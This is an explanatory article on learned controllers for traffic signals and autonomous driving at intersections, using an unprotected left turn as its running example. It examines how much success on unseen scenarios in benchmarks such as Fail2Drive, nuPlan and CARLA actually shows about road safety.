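# Learned controllers at busy intersections: what success on unseen traffic scenarios does and does not show

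## Learned controllers at intersections and how they are tested

A controller, or policy, is the rule that turns what a system observes into an action. Engineers can write that rule by hand or obtain it by training, either by fitting it to recorded data or by letting a program try actions and keep the ones that score well. A rule obtained by training is called a learned controller. Some learned controllers drive a vehicle through an intersection, and others set the traffic signals. Developers of both kinds often report good results in traffic scenarios that were absent from training. Whether such a result is evidence of safety on the road depends on how they trained the controller and what they tested.

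*About Intersection Safety*, a statistics page of the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), attributes roughly a quarter of American traffic deaths and about half of traffic injuries each year to intersections. In 2022, 12,036 of 42,514 deaths involved an intersection. Of those, 4,204 involved an intersection with signals, including 983 pedestrian deaths. The counts are somewhat high because they include crashes at driveway entrances.

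### Setting the signals

Most traffic signals involve no learning. A fixed-time signal follows a timetable that engineers drew up from past traffic counts. An actuated signal uses detectors and simple rules to extend a green while vehicles keep arriving and end it when they stop. Adaptive systems keep adjusting their timings to measured or predicted traffic. Learned signal control is a newer form of adaptive control that researchers have so far studied mostly in simulation.

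Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained such a controller for a simulated four-way junction. At each decision step, its observation is how many vehicles stand or move in each approach lane and how many seconds of green each signal phase has had so far (zero if it is red). Its action is to choose which of eight pairs of compatible phases to serve next. A neural network gives each pair a probability, and the software blocks pairs that would break the timing rules, because every green has a minimum length and every change needs its yellow and all-red interval. The signals show the chosen pair until the next change is possible. The controller then receives fresh counts and a reward, which is minus the total delay of all vehicles divided by 300 seconds. For example, twenty vehicles with 30 seconds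 of delay each would make a reward of −2.

The learned part chooses only among permissible options, so bad training leads to long queues rather than conflicting greens. The simulated junction is also simplified, with a protected phase for every left turn, no right turns, and no entry for pedestrians in the observation. Other designs use different inputs and actions. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) lists earlier controllers that take in the position and speed of individual cars, and others whose only action is to keep the current phase or switch.

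### Driving the vehicle

A driving controller repeats the same loop much faster. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use the open-source driving simulator CARLA. In these papers, the observation may be camera images, laser scans (lidar), a bird's-eye map or the simulator's own record of the vehicle's motion. The action may be steering, throttle and brake values, or a choice from a short list of manoeuvres.

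A driving controller's actions affect what it observes later, which makes driving harder to learn and to test than a task such as labelling photographs. For example, a car is waiting in the middle of a junction to turn left on a green light. An oncoming car is 60 metres away and approaching at 30 mph, and a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb. The controller holds the brake. A tenth of a second later, the oncoming car is 1.3 metres closer, the pedestrian has moved a few centimetres, and the controller computes its next output from the new observation. If it had let the car creep forward instead, the oncoming driver might have slowed down, and the next observation would have been different.

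There are broadly two ways to train a controller of this kind. In imitation learning, developers take recordings of human driving and adjust the controller until its output matches what the human did. The recordings show ordinary competent driving in abundance but very few near misses, and a controller that drifts slightly off the human path can end up in situations for which it has no example at all. In reinforcement learning the controller acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each step. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the value *V* of a situation, meaning the total reward likely to follow from it. Training then compares what happened with what the critic expected:

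*A* = *r* + *γV*(next situation) − *V*(current situation)

Here *r* is the reward just received and *γ* is a discount on later rewards, which Kwesiga and colleagues set at 0.99. If *A*, the advantage, is positive, the action went better than expected and training makes it more likely. If *A* is negative, training makes the action less likely. More than 80% of the studies that Delavari and colleagues reviewed use "model-free" methods, in which the controller learns only from outcomes, without building an explicit model of how traffic moves. The controller's behavior therefore depends heavily on the reward. If the car is rewarded only for getting across quickly, it learns to drive recklessly, and if it is only penalized for collisions, it may never turn.

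The older alternative is rule-based planning, where engineers write conditions such as "turn only if the oncoming car is more than six seconds away". Anyone can read and check such a rule, but it covers only the situations its writers thought of.

Current driving systems combine these approaches. Waymo, whose cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, describes its system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Learned models fuse the camera, lidar and radar data, predict what other road users will do, and generate the car's path. The simulator in which the driving software practises and the "critic" that grades its driving are also learned. This critic is a larger system than the critic network described above. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of manual driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds them, and it also trains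 the software by reinforcement learning in simulation. A separate onboard layer then checks every proposed path. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the check covers physical limits and traffic law, but the company calls this layer AI-based too, so it is not simply a list of hand-written rules.

Some developers instead use a pure end-to-end system, in which a single network turns raw images into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on such systems introduces risks. Waymo sells the other approach, so he has an interest in saying this, but a system that outputs an explicit path does give a checker something to inspect.

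### The left turn

In countries that drive on the right, a left turn crosses the oncoming lanes. The turn is unprotected when it has no green arrow of its own and oncoming traffic has a green light at the same time. The running example is a vehicle making an unprotected left turn at a busy junction with traffic lights, while people are on the crosswalk of the street it is about to enter.

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) catalogues 21 driving behaviours and assigns this turn the heaviest safety load. That rating is the judgement of three engineers at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, not a crash statistic, and they call their catalogue illustrative. Their specification shows why the turn is difficult. The vehicle may start only if the signal permits it, the gap in oncoming traffic is long enough and nobody is in the crosswalk it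 will cross.

Whether a gap in oncoming traffic is long enough for a turn depends more on time than distance. A car 60 metres away at 30 mph arrives in about 4.5 seconds, so the gap is too short if the turn takes five. The minimum gap should be longer in poor visibility, as Shinde and colleagues note. Right of way is mostly clear, since the turning vehicle yields to oncoming traffic and pedestrians, but it may also have to coordinate with a car turning left from the opposite side, which can hide a motorcycle in the lane behind it. The signal phase also limits the time available, because a vehicle still waiting in the junction when the light changes has to clear it.

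Pedestrians are harder to predict than the layout of an intersection suggests. *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes a left turn at night in which the person on the crosswalk may stop or turn back halfway, and glare makes it hard to judge the distance and speed of an approaching vehicle. The car should keep yielding and not assume that the crossing will clear at a steady pace. Even when there is a gap in oncoming traffic, the car can't use it while the pedestrian is still on the crosswalk, because it would have to stop across the oncoming lanes.

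### Scenarios and test cases

Testers cut traffic like this into scenarios: short stretches with a road layout, road users and their movements over time. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, distinguished three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car turns left across oncoming traffic while a pedestrian crosses". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range, sometimes with a probability distribution over it. A concrete scenario fixes every value. For the left turn, with invented numbers, the last two might look like this:

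| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the oncoming car | 20–40 mph | 33 mph |
| Time until it reaches the crossing point | 2–8 s | 4.5 s |
| Pedestrian's start, after the turn begins | 0–4 s | 1.5 s |
| Walking speed | 0.5–2 m/s | 1.2 m/s |

Testers can run only concrete scenarios, and each logical scenario contains infinitely many of them. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a test case as a concrete scenario with pass/fail criteria, such as the car not touching anyone.

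*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. It covers an unprotected left turn and the response to a pedestrian at a crosswalk in separate tests, whereas the running example requires both at once. The left-turn test had 91 concrete cases, each run three times because neither the software nor the test rig behaves identically every time. Collisions occurred in 7 of the 273 runs (2.56%), and the software failed because the test rules allow none. It was usually cautious, though. Before the two paths crossed, it was "ultra-conservative" in about two-thirds of the runs and "aggressive" in a tenth. The software passed the pedestrian test, which had 50 cases, without a collision.

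### Where the system should work, and how to test it there

Liu and colleagues also stated the conditions for their tests, which were American city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daytime, in sunny or cloudy weather. Engineers call such conditions the operational design domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines it as the operating conditions a system is designed for, including restrictions on place, weather, time of day, and type of road or traffic. The night-time turn with glare lies outside the Michigan domain, so the 273 runs did not test it. A domain also does not specify how often each situation inside it occurs, which requires an operational profile, a probability distribution over scenarios.

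Controllers can also be tested open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the developer feeds the controller a recording and compares its output with what the human driver did. Suppose the human waited for an oncoming van and the controller's output is to go. The test records a disagreement, but it can't show whether the van's driver would have braked or hit the car, because the recorded van doesn't react. In a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a track, the controller's action changes what happens next. Waymo compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay and considers it insufficient for rare and fast-moving situations. Closed-loop simulation results, however, depend on the simulated van driver reacting as a real one would.

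A held-out test uses material that the developers kept out of training and out of every design choice. With recordings of left turns from twelve junctions, they might train on ten and set two aside. If they then look at the results on those two, adjust the reward and test again, the two junctions no longer count as held out, even though the controller never trained on them. Kwesiga and colleagues found that many studies of signal control test a controller on the same traffic demand they trained it on. Their own tests include demand patterns (how many drivers go from each approach to each exit) that were new to the controller. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) lists unexpected demand and unfamiliar road networks as key remaining challenges before practical deployment. A new scenario can be anything from a slightly shorter gap at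 a familiar junction to a city the controller has never driven in.

### From a score to a claim about the road

The argument from such a test to road safety has several steps. Developers train a controller on some data and score it on held-out scenarios. They or others then use the score to estimate a failure rate, and use that rate to support a claim about the road. The step from score to failure rate is easy to miss because both can look like percentages. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of failure per scenario as the chance of failure in a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile. Test suites are rarely drawn this way. Liu and colleagues deliberately sampled high-risk cases more densely, which is sensible for finding faults, but 7 collisions in 273 runs is therefore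 not the rate at which the software would crash on real left turns. To estimate a crash rate, they ran a different test, with whole trips through simulated traffic and a statistical correction for the extra danger they had added. The result was about three crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. Applying this simulator estimate to real streets requires the further assumption that traffic there behaves as it did in the simulation.

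## What counts as an unseen scenario

Developers call many kinds of new scenarios unseen, but a claim of success in a new city is far stronger than a claim of success when only the cars' starting positions are new. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to distinguish such claims. "Zero-shot" means that the controller has to perform in new situations without further training in them.

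### Training contexts and test contexts

Kirk and colleagues start from a family of related situations and label each member with a context, *c*. The context is whatever stays fixed during one run but can change between runs. For the left turn it might include the junction's layout, the weather, the amount of traffic and the temperament of the oncoming drivers. The position of the oncoming car changes during a run, so it belongs to the state instead. The controller can observe some of the context, such as the number of lanes, but not how patient the oncoming driver is.

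In any one context, a controller *π* earns some expected total reward. Averaging this over a set of contexts *C*, weighted by how often each occurs, gives a score *R*(*π*, *C*). Developers train on one set and test on another, and the generalisation gap is the difference:

gap = *R*(*π*, *C*<sub>train</sub>) − *R*(*π*, *C*<sub>test</sub>)

The gap between training and test scores means little without the test score itself, because a controller that acts at random does equally badly on both sets of scenarios and so has a gap of about zero.

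This setup does not by itself make generalisation possible. As Kirk and colleagues note, it is easy to construct a family in which the training contexts contain no information about the test contexts. Generalisation therefore depends on an assumption about how the two sets are related, usually that both come from the same distribution. Suppose a program generates 10,000 left turns at random and the developers hold back 500 for testing. Those 500 are new to the controller, but they use the same junctions and the same model of how people drive. Kirk and colleagues think such a test rules out memorising and little else. A stronger test draws the two sets from different distributions, for example by training in one city and testing in another.

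In *IntersectionZoo*, Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test on simulated copies of real American junctions. Their controllers set the acceleration of a third of the vehicles to try to cut emissions from all of them. One test used the same city for training and evaluation, either Salt Lake City (282 junctions) or Atlanta (621). Another used only combinations of feature values left out of training, and a third moved controllers trained in Salt Lake City to Atlanta. The algorithms often failed even within a single city, so their performance had little room to fall in the harder tests.

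### Interpolation, extrapolation and new combinations

Suppose a controller has practised left turns against cars approaching at 20 to 40 mph, always with an empty crosswalk. It has also practised yielding to pedestrians, always with no oncoming traffic. An oncoming car at 33 mph is then interpolation, even if that exact speed never came up, because it falls within the practised range. A car at 55 mph is extrapolation. A car at 33 mph together with a pedestrian is a new combination of familiar elements. New combinations are easy to miss because a checklist of the training data would include both oncoming cars and pedestrians. The separate Autoware tests by Liu and colleagues leave out the same combination.

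Kirk and colleagues also rank these by likely difficulty. Interpolating on a numerical scale is easiest. New combinations that involve categories, such as types of weather, come next, followed by values beyond the training range on a numerical scale. A category that never occurred in training, such as the controller's first tram, is hardest. The difficulty also rises with the number of factors that are new at once, and falls if training covered a wide range. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to act correctly outside the training range. For example, training on speeds of 20 to 40 mph does not determine what the controller will do at 55 mph.

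Whether a test scenario counts as interpolation or extrapolation depends on which parameters the tester lists. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a new sample as interpolation only if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data, which is the region that weighted averages of the training samples can reach. They argue that this almost never happens in data with more than about 100 dimensions. A colour image of only 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, so at the pixel level practically every camera frame is extrapolation, including frames that a controller handles well. The distinction is useful only for scenario parameters such as speed and gap, and a tester who leaves headlight glare off the list can mistake a night-time test for interpolation.

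### How far from training?

The table gives a rough order, from the smallest departure from training to the largest.

| What is new | Example for the left turn |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Same junction and traffic settings, but the cars start elsewhere |
| Speeds and gaps | A 37 mph car leaves a 4.1-second gap |
| Traffic demand | A concert ends and the oncoming stream doubles |
| Junction | The turn crosses three oncoming lanes instead of two |
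| City or traffic rules | Traffic keeps left, so the turn across it is a right turn |
| Behaviour of others | Oncoming drivers speed up when the car starts to turn |
| Kind of object | A deer is standing on the crosswalk |
| Event at many junctions | A power cut switches off every signal in the district |

Demand is the only row with a convenient measure of distance. Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions by summing *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all outcomes. For example, if a signal controller trains at a junction where 80% of the traffic runs north–south, the divergence from training is about 0.03 when that share falls to 70% and about 0.83 when 80% of the traffic runs east–west instead. This measure covers only traffic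 volumes, and Taschin and colleagues knew of only one earlier work devoted to measuring such shifts.

They also distinguish two ways new demand can cause trouble. In the first, the queues are longer than any in training, so the controller's input is unfamiliar. More training data can fix that. In the second, the queue is an ordinary eight cars, but forty more are on their way from the concert. The input is familiar, but the right decision has changed. More data helps less here because the detectors don't show what is coming.

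Moving to a new city usually changes several of the conditions in the table at once. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layouts all differ. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) took driving software developed on recordings from North America and Singapore and tested it on 1,182 scenarios from four German cities and San Francisco. The layouts and local driving styles were new, and there were far more pedestrians and cyclists. Testing in a new city is realistic, but if the score drops, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

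Other researchers try to vary one thing at a time. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), a paper on predicting where vehicles will go, uses one dataset with unseen cities and weather, and another with test manoeuvres missing from the training data. Researchers can also create harder tests by dividing existing recordings differently between training and testing. *ControlledShifts* (2026) lists earlier work that held out particular road geometries, subtly risky scenarios, or new pairings of a vehicle's own situation with the surrounding traffic.

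New behaviour by other people is hard to recognise at first, because an oncoming car looks like any other until it accelerates. New objects are visibly different, and *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) isolates their effect by pairing routes in the CARLA simulator. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The paper introduces 17 new classes of scenario because the usual CARLA benchmarks test controllers on scenarios from their training. Some of the new classes require a response that is rare in the training data, such as stopping and waiting when obstacles block both lanes. In others, the controller should ignore the new object, such as a traffic cone in the next lane.

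The order of the rows is not a reliable guide to difficulty, since a controller may cope with a new city and still hit an odd-looking obstacle on a familiar street. The last row also differs from the others because a power cut exposes every car with the same controller to the same unfamiliar conditions within minutes, whereas a badly designed junction causes trouble for the cars that pass through it. Adding more junctions to a test, one at a time, does not show what happens when all those cars are affected at once.

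### Novelty the controller creates itself

A controller trained by imitation can drift from what the human drivers did, even on a street that its training data covers well. If the car creeps half a metre further into the junction than they did, the controller's next output is less reliable and may take the car even further from where they drove.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quantify how mistakes can compound when a controller imitates a human expert. Let *ε* be the controller's chance of a wrong action per step in the situations the expert gets into, and *T* the number of steps. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number would be *Tε*. In the worst case, a single mistake takes the controller into a situation its training never covered, and every later step goes wrong too. The expected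 number of mistakes is then at most *T*²*ε*. For a ten-second turn with ten decisions a second and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two formulas give 0.1 and 10 mistakes. Most driving is more forgiving, but in some problems errors do grow with the square of *T*.

The outlook can be even worse when the action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs a problem in which an early error can grow by a factor of 17/16 per step until it reaches a ceiling. Without the ceiling, the error would grow roughly 380-fold over 100 steps.

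Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developers let the controller drive, record the situations it reaches, ask the expert what to do in each, add the answers to the training data and train again. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the expected cost then grows roughly in proportion to *T*. Reinforcement learning has a similar advantage, because the controller practises in states its own actions produce, at least in the simulator.

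An open-loop test cannot reveal this kind of drift, because the recording puts the car back on the human driver's path at every step. Canevaro and colleagues test for it in a closed-loop test, separate from their test on new cities, by adding random errors to the acceleration and steering commands. In one version each error is independent of the last, and in another the errors persist for about half a second, like a gust of crosswind. The software has to bring the car back after the errors push it off course.

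### Two published claims

Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a controller to drive a car through junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. During training, it could get help from the simulator's rule-based driver when it was uncertain. The test used one T-junction and two four-way intersections that were absent from training. The controller got through in 74% of attempts with traffic at three-quarters of the simulator's capacity, and in 61% at full capacity. In the remaining attempts, it collided, left the road or ran out of time.

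This is a fairly mild test on new junctions. The simulator, the sensors and the two types of junction were the same as in training. The method of generating traffic, which varied the vehicles' shape, speed and position in the lane, also appears from the description to have been the same. The controller chose only the acceleration, while a separate route-following program did the steering, so the controller mostly didn't have to deal with unfamiliar curves. Abouelazm and colleagues do not state how many junctions they trained on, which matters because success on three new junctions would be more impressive after training on four than after training on forty. They also used the three held-out junctions to compare several versions of their method and choose the best, so by a strict standard those junctions were no longer held out.

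The other claim sounds broader. *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports success at five unseen intersections, up from two in a 2023 preprint. In the simulations, robot vehicles and human drivers share intersections that have no traffic lights. Each robot vehicle decides only whether to stop at the entrance or go, and it partly replaces a traffic signal by holding back the cars behind it. The researchers trained the controller on four intersections in Colorado Springs. The five unseen ones are two other real intersections, one of them three-way, and three that the researchers designed.

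The published figures make it possible to check how new these junctions were:

| | Incoming lanes | Vehicles per hour per lane |
|---|---|---|
| Four training junctions | 16–21 | 789–1,157 |
| Real four-way junction | 24 | 987 |
| Real three-way junction | 10 | 1,115 |
| Three invented junctions | 12, 16 and 28 | 550, 412 and 235 |

Both real junctions have more or fewer lanes than any in training, but their demand per lane is inside the training range. The invented junctions go outside the range, towards lighter traffic, and all three carry almost the same total of about 6,600 vehicles an hour. In the terms used above, these tests combine new layouts with some extrapolation in demand, mostly in the easier direction.

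Much also stayed the same between training and testing. The human drivers followed the same mathematical model. The controller received every junction in the same fixed format, with eight streams of traffic, and the unused streams were set to zero at the three-way junction. A hand-written rule kept robot vehicles out while conflicting traffic was in the junction, and the simulator's own collision avoidance could override them. Wang and colleagues measured success as average waiting time with these protections in place. When robot vehicles made up at least 60–70% of traffic, waits were generally shorter than with traffic lights. This result concerns congestion and provides very little evidence about whether the controller would avoid a crash by itself.

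The study also includes a blackout, in which the traffic lights fail and the robot vehicles take over. The controller had trained at these same junctions without lights, so the conditions were familiar and the blackout does not belong in the last row of the earlier table. Wang and colleagues did retrain the controller for a change in traffic rules, so that it could also control right turns, as would be necessary where traffic keeps left.

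## How far learned controllers carry over to new scenarios

Learned controllers usually do worse in new scenarios, but the loss ranges from a few per cent to complete failure. The size of the loss depends on what is new in the scenario, how developers trained the controller and how much of the driving they left to it.

### New objects on a familiar street

Fail2Drive measures this loss most cleanly because it pairs each unaltered route with an altered one. In April 2026, Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned driving models on 100 pairs, with three random seeds each. The routes average 219 metres and all lie in one large CARLA town. On average, the models succeeded 63% of the time on the unaltered routes and 48% on the altered ones, a drop of 15 percentage points. The published average drop of 22.8% is relative to each model's own success rate on the unaltered routes.

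The better models mostly dropped further. PlanT 2.0 fell from 85% to 58%. SimLingo fell from 79% to 55%, even though it builds on a vision-language model with broad pretraining on images and text. The weaker Orion fell only from 52% to 46%. For the four strongest models, the size of the drop depended heavily on what the altered route required. The percentages below refer to a combined measure of success and driving quality.

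| What the altered route requires | Example | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar action | Waiting behind trucks that block the whole road | 54% |
| Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle | A car parked at an odd angle | 34% |
| Slowing for an unfamiliar object | A deer in place of a pedestrian | 7% |
| No reaction | Roadworks in the opposite lane | 4% |

PlanT 2.0 has no cameras and receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so camera errors can't explain its failures. It lost 70% of its score when something blocked the whole road. It scored 100 at standard roadworks, but 0 when the testers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to the cones rather than the blocked lane. TransFuser++, which has both cameras and lidar, depended similarly on the warning sign.

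The most extreme case is a wall across the road, usually printed with a life-size photograph of a street. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0, which means they never succeeded, even when the wall was plain brick. TransFuser++ failed although it uses lidar, which measures distance and is unaffected by a printed photograph.

In standard CARLA, only emergency vehicles take the test car's right of way. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided noticeably more often when an ordinary car took it instead. This case is less exotic and matters more for junctions. In the left-turn example, the ordinary car would be an oncoming one that runs the light.

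Scores drop most in the scenarios with a blocked road, a wall or a group of pedestrians walking in the lane, but the familiar versions of these scenarios have no obstacle at all. The comparison is between an easy drive and a hard one, so the absolute result (a score of zero at the wall) is more informative than the size of the drop.

On the same routes, a rule-based driving program had a 97% success rate on the familiar versions and 95% on the altered ones. The program extends PDM-Lite, which gets more than perfect perception. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaRL* that PDM-Lite also knows the type and parameters of each upcoming scenario and applies special rules to some of them. Gerstenecker and colleagues then added rules for their new scenarios. The result therefore doesn't show that hand-written rules generalise better, but it does show that the routes are solvable,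 so an impossible test can't explain the learned models' failures.

### New cities

Canevaro and colleagues measured a broader and less controlled change in July 2026. They took planners built for nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives with a simulator and a scoring system, and ran them without further training on their scenarios from Germany and San Francisco. A planner in this sense decides where the car goes and gets the positions of other road users as given. Three of the five planners represent the main ways of building one:

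- CaRL learned by reinforcement learning.
- PDM-Closed uses hand-written rules. It generates several candidate paths, simulates each and takes the best.
- Diffusion Planner learned by imitating recorded human drivers.

The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, comfort, speed and distance from others. A serious violation such as an at-fault collision sets it to zero for that scenario. These are the results with the other road users replayed from the recordings:

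| | Score, usual nuPlan test | Score, new cities | At-fault collisions, new cities | Progress compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.9 | 72.6 | 10.75% | 83% |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 48.1 | 10.75% | 50% |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 37.5 | 21.1% | 49% |
| Recorded human driver | 96.4 | 90.7 | 0% | 99% |

The three planners' scores differed by four points on the usual test and by 35 points in the new cities. A developer who had only the usual test could not have predicted the larger gap.

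CaRL scores higher than PDM-Closed on progress but not on safety. Both caused a collision in about one scenario in nine, and each scenario lasts only 15 seconds. When Jaeger and colleagues ran the usual nuPlan test, the three planners' collision scores corresponded to rates of roughly 2–4%. The two studies did not use identical set-ups, but collisions seem to have been at least four times as frequent in the new cities, for both the learned planners and the rule-based one.

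CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed also varied widely between cities. In Munich, CaRL scored 57.6 and PDM-Closed 57.0. In Sindelfingen, a town near Stuttgart that supplied 490 of the 1,182 scenarios, CaRL scored 73.5 and PDM-Closed 27.2. Without Sindelfingen, CaRL's average lead shrinks from about 24 points to 9, so the size of the lead depends heavily on which towns were included.

Some published examples resemble the running example. In one unprotected left turn, several planners did not properly account for oncoming traffic. In a right turn across a crowded crosswalk, Diffusion Planner and PDM-Closed drove on and collided, CaRL yielded, and the imitation-based planner PlanTF hardly moved.

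One reservation about CaRL's result is that its training reward closely resembles the score. At each step the reward is

*r* = *RC* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … − *T*

where *RC* is the percentage of the route covered in that step, each *p* is a factor between 0 and 1 that penalises a lesser fault such as speeding, and *T* is a deduction for a serious one such as a collision. A collision also ends the run, so no further reward can follow. Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward so that a perfect drive earns the maximum under both the reward and the benchmark's score. CaRL therefore practised for something very like the exam, whereas Diffusion Planner practised resembling people. This can't be the whole explanation, though. PDM-Closed also pursues much the same criteria as the score, and it lost 45 points.

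The scores from before and after the move are also not directly comparable, because Canevaro and colleagues loosened several thresholds for the new cities. The distance a car could stray outside the drivable area without a violation rose from 0.3 metres to 3, about the width of a lane, and the minimum time to collision fell from 1 second to half a second. The change had a good reason, since under the original thresholds the recorded human drivers' score fell from about 90 to 65, mostly because the system marked safe manoeuvres in tight, crowded streets as violations. But the planners' losses would probably look even larger with the original thresholds. The collision figures do not depend on these changes.

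The planners also differed in how well they handled random steering and acceleration errors. On the usual nuPlan scenarios, under the strongest persistent errors, CaRL's score fell from 93.9 to 87.1, PDM-Closed's from 92.8 to 70.5 and Diffusion Planner's from 89.9 to 52.9. Independent errors at the same setting lowered all three scores less, because an error in one direction is soon followed by one in the other. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted from the centre of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, which is the compounding of errors that Ross and colleagues described in theory. Diffusion Planner had trained on artificially disturbed situations but had not practised driving out of them itself.

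Canevaro and colleagues also combined the two tests and concluded that noise makes the difficulties of a new city worse. Noise did lower scores further in the new cities, but by less than one might expect. The strongest persistent errors lowered Diffusion Planner's score by 37 points in familiar settings and by 7 in the new cities. A likely reason is that many of its scenarios there already scored zero.

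### One town to another, one manoeuvre to another

CaRL's training covered several real cities. Controllers with narrower training have done far worse. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) trained controllers by reinforcement learning in a single CARLA town, Town 2. Its own design used a vision-language model during training to judge how dangerous a scene looked, and included that judgement in the reward. On new routes in Town 2, this design completed 57% of its attempts, against 40% for each of two earlier designs. In four other CARLA towns, its average success rate was 6%, against 7% and 14% for the earlier designs, so its lead in Town 2 did not carry over.

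Huang and colleagues stress that their controller had the lowest average collision speed in all four new towns, about 5 km/h compared with 11 km/h for the other two controllers, which makes its collisions less dangerous for whoever is hit. But it did not have the fewest collisions, and in Town 3 it had the most of the three. In Town 2, doubling the number of vehicles from 20 to 40 cut its success rate from 57% to 33%, a much smaller loss than new streets caused with a familiar amount of traffic.

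*Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer to a new manoeuvre rather than a new town. The learned controllers were trained to cross a junction without traffic lights and then, with no retraining, had to join a highway from a slip road. The study compared three designs. In the first, a neural network did everything, including the steering. The second used no learning. An optimiser planned the car's motion 16 steps ahead from a physical model of the car and a path supplied in advance, and a simple rule braked when a collision seemed near. The third kept the optimiser and used a neural network only to choose the target speed. Each design had 1,000 attempts at each traffic level.

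| Success rate | Junction, dense traffic | Merging, light or moderate traffic | Merging, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network does everything | 53.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimiser only | 62.8% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Network sets speed, optimiser drives | 67.3% | 100% | 83.3% |

The network that did everything left the road within the first few steps of every merging attempt. The other two designs did better at merging than at the junction, so merging was not the harder task. The network had learned steering commands that suited only the junction's geometry.

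The third design's success on the highway is weak evidence that its learned part generalises, because the optimiser without any learned part did slightly better in dense traffic. The physical model and the supplied path carried over. The learned speed choices helped at the junction but hurt performance on the slip road. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge this reversal and call for work on adapting the learned part. The simulator is also simple, and its surrounding cars take no action to avoid a crash, so the absolute rates mean little outside it.

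### Practice against copies of itself

The best evidence that a learned controller can carry over to new scenarios comes from self-play, in which every road user in the simulator runs the same controller and training uses the experience of all of them. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the surrounding traffic becomes more competent as the controller improves, so practice gets harder without anyone designing harder scenarios.

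Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving controller at Apple through self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow. One training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. It takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and costs under $8,000, at the quoted rate of less than $5 per million kilometres. Training uses no recordings of human driving.

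The simulator uses only eight maps, with 136 kilometres of lanes between them, which it randomly stretches, skews and mirrors. Much of the variety comes from the other road users, which may be cars, trucks, cyclists or pedestrians. Each gets its own random weighting of the rewards for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, obeying signals and so on. As a result, some drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The controller has access to its own weighting but not to those of other road users. When it turns left, it therefore has no advance information about whether an oncoming car will follow the traffic rules.

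Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one controller, without further training, on three benchmarks: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator that uses scenes recorded by Waymo. On each benchmark, it beat the best previous controller specialized for it. In Waymax it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios, or 0.4%. The researchers examined every case and judged that in five of them the controller was at fault and could have avoided the collision. In most of the others, a simulated car drove into it or the scene began with two road users already overlapping. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the researchers attributed none to the controller.

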